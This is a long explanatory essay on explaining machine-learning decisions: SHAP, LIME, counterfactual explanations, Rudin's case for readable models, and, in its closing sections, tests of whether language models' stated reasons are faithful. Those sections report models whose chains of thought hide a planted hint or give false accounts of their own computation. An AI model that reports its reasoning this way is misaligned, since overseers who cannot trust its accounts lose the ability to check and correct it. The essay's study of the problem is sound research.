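The officer went wrong because income and tenure add more to the score together than they do separately. Income alone adds 20 points, tenure alone adds 10, and having both adds a bonus of another 20. Without his tenure, the applicant would lose those 10 points and the whole bonus, but his Shapley value for tenure includes only half the bonus. No other division would have solved the problem, because losing tenure lowers the score by 30 points and losing income lowers it by 40, which makes 70, and there are only 50 points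 to divide.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The pneumonia records had 46 features, which can be combined in about 70 trillion ways. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. In practice, the software estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

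### What to put in place of a missing input

To find the score "without tenure", the software has to replace tenure with something, because most models cannot handle a blank. The loan example used the worse of two values, but SHAP normally averages over other people in the data. Suppose half of all applicants have a good income, half have long tenure, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 60, which leaves only 30 points to divide. The Shapley values become 17.5 for income and 12.5 for tenure, even though the model and the applicant have not changed.

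When features are related, the result also depends on which other people the software averages over. Suppose a simpler model gives 60 points for a good income and 40 for a poor one, and ignores everything else. Half the applicants live in the north of the city and have good incomes, and the other half live in the south and have poor ones. If the software fills in a northerner's missing income from other northerners, then knowing his postcode raises his expected score from 50 to 60, as knowing his income does. SHAP then credits 5 points to his postcode and 5 to his income, although the model doesn't use postcodes.

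The software can avoid this by filling in the income from all applicants, wherever they live. Income then gets 10 points and postcode gets zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that only this version, called interventional, guarantees zero for a feature that makes no difference to the model. But the calculation now includes northerners with poor incomes, who do not exist, so an explanation may depend on how the model treats impossible cases. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested attribution methods on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations, and warns that mixing values in this way will typically produce states outside the system's normal range.

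Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the version that respects relations between features, then allowed a computational shortcut that assumes features are independent. An officer worried about discrimination by postcode needs to know which version her software uses, because a non-zero value for postcode might mean that the model uses postcode, or only that postcode is associated with something the model uses.

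### Imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME. It does not divide up a score, but builds a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. The software first makes thousands of variations on the case by switching some of its features off, and runs the complex model on each. It then gives more weight to the variations that are most like the original and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. It picks the formula g that minimises

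Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here z is one of the variations, f(z) is the complex model's output for it, g(z) is the simple formula's, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original case. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which might rule out any formula with more than ten features.

In the loan example, there are only four possible applicants, and no weighted sum fits all four scores, so the best fit depends on how much weight each applicant gets. If all four count equally, the best formula gives tenure 20 points, the same as SHAP. If an applicant's weight halves with each changed feature, it gives about 23. As the weights concentrate on the closest cases, the number approaches 30, which is how many points the applicant would actually lose without tenure. Whoever sets the width of the neighbourhood therefore partly decides the explanation.

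LIME has exposed faults in trained programs. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who sees these words can tell that the program would fail on messages from elsewhere, which the accuracy figure did not show.

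Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged two limits. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, hiding patches of a photograph will not reveal that reason. And if the model's behaviour is very irregular even close to the case being explained, no weighted sum will be faithful to it. The software can at least measure how well its weighted sum fits the variations it tried, and show the user the result.

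### The nearest case with a different outcome

A refused applicant may care less about how his score was made up than about what would have got him the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling him exactly that. A counterfactual explanation states that the system returned this score because certain features had these values, and that it would have returned a different score if they had had those values and everything else had stayed the same. To find one, the software searches for a changed case x′ that minimises

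λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real applicant, y′ is the score he needs and d measures how far the changed case is from the real one. The software keeps increasing λ until the score is close enough to y′.

An applicant with a good income and short tenure scores 60, and the nearest approved case is the same person with long tenure. Someone with neither needs both, since either alone leaves him below 65. The man who has both and was thinking of changing jobs would learn that losing either means refusal. These answers are correct because they come from running the model on the applicant's changed details. They also reveal very little of the model, which appeals to companies that want to keep it secret.

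But each counterfactual covers only one change, and many others may work, so Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several. They also warn that a factor may have mattered even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For example, if the applicant's race is different in the nearest approved case, his race affected how the model treated him, but it may have mattered even if it is the same.

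Defining the distance d also requires someone to decide whether an extra year in a job is a bigger change than £1,000 less debt. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that the distance should reflect how hard the change would be for the particular applicant, which the bank does not know and the applicant may misjudge. With images, the search can also produce an unrealistic case, because changes too small for a person to see can make a network label a picture as something completely different. That shows how the network behaves but doesn't help explain why it recognised the original.

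### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

People who use these tools at work often run several of them on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had come across conflicting explanations. They minded if the tools differed on which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction, but not if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One described a refused loan for which one tool showed bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another showed it counting against it.

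Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. They trained a neural network on records of 4,937 American defendants, with seven features each. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP mostly agreed about which patches of a picture mattered, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings, but two of the gradient methods, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

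In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two tools can disagree and both be right. SHAP's 20 points for tenure and the 30 from a narrow version of LIME are both correct, because SHAP divides up the score while LIME describes how the score responds to small changes in the inputs. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, makes this point about the whole field and proposes that each explanation come with a record of its sources, assumptions and limitations. Such a record would help the data scientist with the bankruptcy problem if she knew which question she wanted to answer. Zhong adds that fitting a method into the scheme does not show that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands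 them.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

The officer's mistake about tenure was one of size, but people can also get the direction wrong. Suppose one bank's model gives 40 points to people with no credit cards, adds 20 for each of the first two cards, and subtracts 10 for each card after that. Another bank's model gives 40 points plus 5 for every card. A customer with four cards scores 60 at both banks, and compared with someone who has none, his cards get an attribution of +20 from both models. A fifth card would lower his score to 50 at the first bank and raise it to 65 at the second, so he can't tell from the attribution whether another card would help or hurt him. A customer with six cards at the first bank would get an attribution of zero, although giving up one card would raise his score by 10.

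*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the numbers the method assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some set of reference cases. Second, if the model is just a sum of separate effects, one per feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

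Suppose someone tries to tell from the attribution alone whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let *a* be her chance of being right about a rising model, in the worst case, and *b* her chance of being right about a falling one, also in the worst case. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1

She could do as well by tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5, or by always answering "rising", which gives 1 + 0. The proof works like the example of the two banks. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, some model has both, because its behaviour further away, where the reference cases are, can be chosen to produce that attribution. The theorem therefore requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this, such as neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be a simple weighted sum.

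This result describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tables (including one of credit applications) and three image collections. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, probably because both questions were about small changes, but all the methods were near chance on images.

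For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival results. The inference may be right, but the Shapley values do not guarantee it.

They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, someone might want to know whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels of an X-ray. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting a reaction, with no false alarms. The loan officer could have found her answer in one run, by entering the applicant again with short tenure and reading off the 60.

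Another remedy is to attribute points to groups of features as well as to single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one number per feature can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that numbers for groups can do better. The bank could similarly report 20 points for income, 10 for tenure and 20 for having both, so the officer would see that losing tenure lowers the score by 30. But 46 features form 1,035 pairs, even before counting larger groups.

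More recent critics have mostly focused on SHAP. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models whose important features can be checked by hand, and finds that some SHAP scores would mislead a decision-maker about which features matter. These cases are artificial, so they do not show how often the problem arises in practice. But since SHAP can fail even on very small models, people need other evidence before trusting it on models with hundreds of features.

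### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin thinks that post hoc explanation is the wrong response to opacity when the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Her argument can be set out like this:

1. If a post hoc explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and throw the black box away.
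2. People keep the black box because no readable explanation matches it completely. So the explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model.
3. Users cannot tell when it is wrong.
4. In a high-stakes decision, people should not trust an explanation that may be wrong about the case in front of them, or a model they know only through such explanations.
5. For most high-stakes decisions, it is possible to build a readable model that is just as accurate.
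6. Therefore, high-stakes decisions should use readable models.

The opening premises hold only for an explanation that is meant to stand in for the whole model. "With short tenure you would score 60" is completely true, even though a bank could not use it in place of the model. Rudin would reply that partial explanations leave out too much. She shows a photograph of a husky with two heat maps of the parts of the image a network used, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps are nearly identical, so they don't explain why the network chose the dog.

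Rudin also argues that a simple model can match a program's output and still explain it wrongly. In American data, race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a simple model that uses race might accurately imitate a program that uses only age and record. It would then attribute a prediction to a feature the program never considered, which is the same mistake as giving the postcode 5 points when the model ignored it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which Rudin considers unproven.

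*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of the argument into its definition of the field. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the second model is completely faithful, the first was not a black box, so in every real case the second model is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. Adding "unknown" is useful because the argument then depends mainly on the third premise, which is open to question. LIME can measure how well its formula fits near a particular case, and a bank could discard any explanation that fits badly. But a good fit shows only that the outputs match. The paper concludes that experts should test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results instead of trying to explain them.

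### Evidence that simple models are accurate enough

Rudin's best-known evidence is a comparison with COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a short list of rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, they predict no arrest. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. It also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

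CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, a further rule must correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm can rule out most of them without checking each one, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute.

The comparison with COMPAS shows that courts do not need a *secret* formula, but not that three rules can match a complex trained model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it is not a neural network, and Rudin suspects that it would be perfectly readable if the company published it. She has other evidence that readable models can match complex ones. Studies of recidivism found that standard machine-learning methods were about as accurate as readable models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition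 in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, and a readable model did just as well as the black boxes. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more from seeing what their models were doing and correcting the data. Caruana's readable pneumonia model also lost no accuracy.

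Rudin offers a reason to expect this. Many different models often predict almost equally well on a given dataset, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model. This is plausible but unproven, and finding the simple model takes more skill and computing than training a black box.

### Images and language

All these examples use tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A picture is a grid of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless, however short. Rudin accepts that readability has to mean something different for pictures. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks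 it came from, and it does reach its answer through these comparisons. A deep network still computes each similarity, though, so a birdwatcher can see that the program matched two heads but not whether it matched them by shape, colour or the blur in the background.

Language is harder still. The manager who asked which supplier to keep received several paragraphs of argument, which no short list of rules could have produced. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models built to be interpretable from the start. It attributes the failures of post hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting well but not for using variables that people could use to explain its output. Post hoc methods may still find a good explanation, but nothing guarantees that one exists. Whether Rudin's fifth premise extends to language depends on how much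 ability, if any, inherently interpretable models have to give up.

The same work uses the Rashomon set to argue against post hoc explanation. If many models predict equally well in different ways, even a faithful explanation of one of them may be arbitrary, because the developers could as easily have ended up with another. This is a good point, but it applies to readable models too. Another list of rules might have predicted arrests in Broward County just as well using different features, and a defendant could fairly ask why the court used this one.

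Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for loans, bail and much of medicine, where the data are in tables and people can try a readable model first. She proposes that organisations selling a black box for such uses should at least have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. For X-rays or written advice, people may have to choose between a post hoc explanation and none. Even Rudin allows that a post hoc explanation can be useful there. She mentions a pneumonia-detection network that had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-rays, which identified the type of machine. She says a readable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

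### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher agrees with Rudin that an explanation like LIME's works differently from the model it describes and sometimes gets the model's predictions wrong, but he denies that this prevents people from understanding the model. Like Elgin, he points to useful falsehoods in science. One explanation of why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours treats them as players in a repeated game, and assumes that the population is infinite and that bats reproduce asexually. These assumptions are false, but they let biologists see how sharing can benefit a bat in the long run.

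Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. It replaces an incomprehensible model with a formula that a person could work out on paper. By giving most features a weight of zero, it shows which ones made no important difference, much as the ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules. It also picks out the patterns that a particular person cares about from the many others in the network. He admits that a mistake can also be simple, so simplicity is only a sign of a good idealisation, and the explanation must also predict well.

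This answers the claim that an explanation must be perfectly faithful to be worth anything. How much it helps the loan officer depends on her purpose. "Income +30, tenure +20" is good enough for learning which of the two mattered more, but not for answering an applicant who asks about changing jobs, because the simplification divides the bonus for having both between the two features. That bonus is decisive in his case, so the simplification fails Strevens's test.

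Fleisher accepts that there is a strong case for using a readable model where it is just as accurate as a black box, and his reply gives no reason to prefer the black box. He and Rudin disagree about the remaining cases, where she thinks post hoc explanations create false confidence and he thinks they provide partial understanding.

### From the model to the world

Scientists increasingly use post hoc explanations to learn about the world as well as about their models. For example, they train a network to predict which patients will develop a disease, identify the features it relies on, and propose that those features are part of the cause. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this conclusion does not follow, even if the network is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

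Scientists check that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Oh and Jin argue that neither check compares the way the model reaches its predictions with the way the world produces the outcomes. A more faithful explanation does not help, because it only describes the model in more detail. They conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided there is some outside support for them, such as an established theory or evidence from similar systems. Showing that a hypothesis is true takes further evidence, such as an experiment on the system itself. They do not object to relying on the model for predictions alone.

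The gap Oh and Jin describe in opaque models also exists in readable ones. The Broward County rules are their own explanation, so the explanation must be faithful. A judge can see that more than three prior offences leads to a prediction of arrest, but not whether people with long records commit more crimes or the police watch them more closely. To find out, she would need evidence about policing in Broward County.

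## What a language model says about its reasons and what its internals show

The manager who asked a language model which of two suppliers to keep got reasons along with the recommendation. Suppose they were that supplier A has delivered on time for three years and supplier B has just raised its prices. Nobody had to run LIME or SHAP to get these reasons, and they are easier to read than a list of numbers. But the model wrote them the same way it writes everything else, so they may not be what produced the recommendation.

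### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running all the text so far, including what it has just written, through its network. So the reasons it writes can affect its answer only if they come before the answer.

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a great deal of it. In a long calculation, the model may depend on intermediate results that it has written down. But if something in the question has already biased the model towards an answer, the chain of thought may end in that answer without having influenced it.

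An explanation that a language model writes after its answer is at best an accurate report on a finished computation. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that such explanations are accurate, because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, without any information about how that process went the first time. They add that the explanations tend to be plausible anyway, because developers train models to write coherent and helpful text and because models tend to agree with the people they are talking to.

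People also make up reasons for their choices. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, mentions an experiment in which psychologists handed people a picture of a face they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed the swap, and the rest gave reasons for choosing that face.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest evaluating a self-explanation as an argument. The manager can check the delivery records. If supplier A has been on time for three years, that supports keeping it no matter what happened inside the network, and she has part of the evidential basis. But she still doesn't know whether something else led the model to recommend it, such as her naming supplier A first. To find that out, someone has to test whether the explanation is faithful.

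### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and nudged them towards a particular answer. In one version, the question followed a few solved examples whose right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought gave other reasons for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the nudge.

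Those models are now several generations old. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tried the same idea on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they inferred that the hint had caused the switch and checked whether this appeared in the chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

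These figures show that a long, careful-looking chain of thought can leave out a decisive influence. They don't show how often that happens when nobody has planted one. The test also doesn't measure whether the other reasons in the text affected the answer. A model might mention the professor and then add three paragraphs of reasons that had no effect.

The test also has a practical problem, because it works only when the model follows the hint, and newer models do so less and less. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They note that Anthropic, which develops Claude, admitted in 2025 that it had no workable test of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may change its answer because of a missing comma, or give two different answers to the same prompt, so one switch after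 a hint is weak evidence that the hint caused it. Researchers have to repeat the question, or compare the hint with another change that shouldn't affect the answer.

### Changing the stated reason

People who give a reason can also be held to it. If a recruiter rejects an applicant for not having a driving licence, and the applicant then produces one, the recruiter should change the decision or at least review it.

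Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or cut it short. How much the answers depended on the text varied by task, from heavily to very little.

The equivalent for a reason given after the answer is to edit the facts that the reason refers to. Rastogi did this in September 2026 with models that had to choose among several answers to a quiz question (the "candidates" in the paper's title). For one question, the models got short profiles of six films and had to say which of two films, *The Hole* or *Nootrukku Nooru*, had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When Rastogi asked which option it had ruled out, it named *The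 Hole in the Wall*, a 1921 film, and gave as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death.

Rastogi then added a sentence to that profile stating that the director had died in 2010, and asked the question again from scratch. The sentence was false, but it could still test the model's stated reason, which was only that the profile lacked this information. The model now chose *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence, although the question wasn't about that film. It kept its original answer when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, and when he put either sentence into the profile of a third film that it had never mentioned. So for this question, the model's stated reason matched something that could change its choice.

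The results were mixed. In one run with three models and about 380 usable questions, only the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option in 25 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence did in 7, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With three other models the counts were 10 and 6, which could easily be chance, and only four of the study's twelve comparisons remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest result was unrelated to the models' reasons. When the same irrelevant sentence was added to two different profiles, it moved the choice only at the option the model had named in 36 cases, and only at the unmentioned option in 9. The named option is probably the model's second choice, so almost any change to its profile may be enough to make the model choose it.

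Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original decisions. All six models were small, and he had to ask them for rejections because they seldom produced any unprompted. He also found that about 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. A reader could catch these errors by checking the profile, without running an experiment.

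In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten open models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then had to make a small change to the text, intended to reverse its own answer, and classify the edited text afresh. A refused loan applicant might ask for the same kind of counterfactual explanation, but here the model, rather than a search procedure, proposes the change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

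In one version of the test, the researchers told the models to identify the key evidence first and then edit it. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and more like what human annotators had marked as important, but less faithful, because the edits reversed the answer less often.

### Whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model

These tests don't measure how useful an explanation is to the person reading it. Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that someone who knows why a model gave one answer should be better at predicting its next one. They use forward simulation, the loan officer's first check, but other language models make the predictions instead of the officer.

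They took seven tables of data, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and turned each row into a question in words. A model reads about a patient, for instance, answers whether he has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then gets a second patient from the same table who differs in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain, and predicts what the model will answer for him. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

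NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The denominator is the share of predictions that the observer got wrong without the explanation, so NSG is the share of those errors that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about a third. NSG is negative if the explanation makes the observer less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five language models as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its answers, removing between 11% and 36.5% of their errors and raising their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The share of errors removed was largest for questions about diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model that answers the same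 question differently on different occasions can't be predicted perfectly.

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it doesn't draw on self-knowledge. For example, any sensible discussion of heart disease might remind the observer that age matters. Mayne and colleagues checked for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer.

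| Family of the model under test | Errors removed by its own explanation | Errors removed by another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better in every model family, by about 2 to 4 points. Mayne and colleagues emphasise this result, which counts against the view that models have no access to how they reach their answers. Even the Gemma models, which write no reasoning before they answer, had a small advantage. But explanations by a model that knew only the question and the answer gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. An observer who predicts better after reading a self-explanation has therefore mostly learned how models in general handle such cases.

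Some explanations were much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight on and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it swerved, although anyone who believed the explanation would have expected it to go straight on again.

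When a task includes a passage to read, how well an observer can predict a model's answers depends heavily on the kind of reasons the observer gets. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small open models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and had GPT-5 mini predict their answers to other questions about the same passage. Explanations the models wrote after answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by about 3 to 4.5 percentage points. Stating only which sentence in the passage had most influenced the answer, as identified by feature attribution, raised it by 10 to 17 points, and chains of thought raised it by 18 to 24.

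Here too, much of the benefit was not specific to the model. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when the observer was predicting Llama and 18 on average when it was predicting the other models. A chain of thought shows the observer how to read the passage, and models that read the same passage tend to reach the same answers.

### Training a model to mention what moved it

If ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, developers could add a reward for them. In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried this on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*). In one of their examples, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers add the word "secretly" before "stayed late", the model may instead answer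 that Jordan wanted to take the credit.

Let I be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 if not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. A faithful explanation mentions the word exactly when it changed the answer, so the model gets a reward whenever M = I. Cheah and colleagues measure success by the correlation between I and M over a set of questions, half of which have I = 1. A model that always or never mentions the inserted word scores zero.

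Both models scored near zero before training. Afterward, Llama scored 0.54 and Qwen 0.40 on inserted words, and the improvement carried over to question sets they had not trained on. It carried over much less to other kinds of influence. When the insertion was somebody's opinion ("My teacher believes the answer is A"), a Llama model trained on single words scored 0.18, and Qwen showed no such transfer.

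In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations around 0.54. But when asked to explain their answers, the models still left the word out or wrote that it had no effect. So a model can have usable information about what affected its answer without including it in its explanations, and a user who reads only the explanations will miss it.

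The reward counts only whether a word appears in the explanation, so a model could mention "secretly" and still give a false account of how it mattered. Trained models also wrote shorter explanations, probably because a shorter explanation is less likely to mention the wrong thing. Cheah and colleagues labeled which words mattered before the training began, but training may have changed the models' answers. Part of the improvement could therefore come from answers that shifted to fit the original labels.

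### Reading the computation itself

All the tests so far treat the model as a black box and compare its words with its behaviour. Researchers who have the weights can instead examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes each token. Activations are as unreadable as the weights, because a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things.

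Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They first trained a substitute for part of the network. It approximates that part's output with 30 million new units, only a few of which are active at a time. They call these units features, though in feature attribution that word means inputs such as income. Researchers name a feature by collecting texts that activate it. If all of these texts are about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

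*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes how to record which features influence which others for a particular prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of points joined by arrows. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives a formal definition. The points stand for the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the active features,

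V = { (ℓ, t, k) : f(ℓ, t, k) > 0 }

where f(ℓ, t, k) is the activity of feature k in layer ℓ at token t. Each arrow carries a number for how much one point contributed to the next. Since thousands of features may be active, researchers delete the weak points and arrows, then combine features with similar meanings into groups.

Claude completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas led to a group of Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to lead to Austin. This looks like reasoning in two steps, but a graph of the substitute does not prove that Claude works the same way, so Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

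### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same researchers directly compared Claude's explanation of an answer with the computation that produced it. They asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school.

The attribution graph showed two paths through the network and no carrying. One path estimated the sum as near 92, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other dealt only with the last digits. A feature in it is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it works like an entry in a memorised table, leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

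The table entry was also active in unexpected places, such as when the model predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

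Claude's explanation is sound as an account of the evidential basis, because it gives a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 = 95 and anyone can check it with a pencil. But it is false as an account of the causal basis, and would mislead someone who wanted to know what mistakes to expect. Someone who believes that the model carries digits would look for errors where it failed to carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit would instead go wrong when the estimate is too inaccurate, and its answer would then be off by exactly ten.

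Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations people have written, and it separately learned to add through whatever weight adjustments reduced its errors.

A model's stated reasons are sometimes closer to what its internals show. In another example, Claude read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and it had to name one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and wrote that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The graph contained a group of features for pre-eclampsia, although the word wasn't in the question. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. A doctor who believed Claude's stated reason would have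 been right about the main step.

In another case, involving a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, Claude chose to ask about chest pain. It gave several reasons, including that the answer would change how urgent the case was. The researchers could not tell from the graph whether urgency had played any part in the choice.

### How often this works and how much labour it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the computation ends up in "error nodes", which stand for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. It copies that pattern from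 the original network and holds it fixed, so if the explanation lies there, the graph won't show it.

In its announcement of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours of human effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. Researchers spend most of that time examining features and sorting them into groups. A manager's question about two suppliers, with contracts attached, might run to thousands of words.

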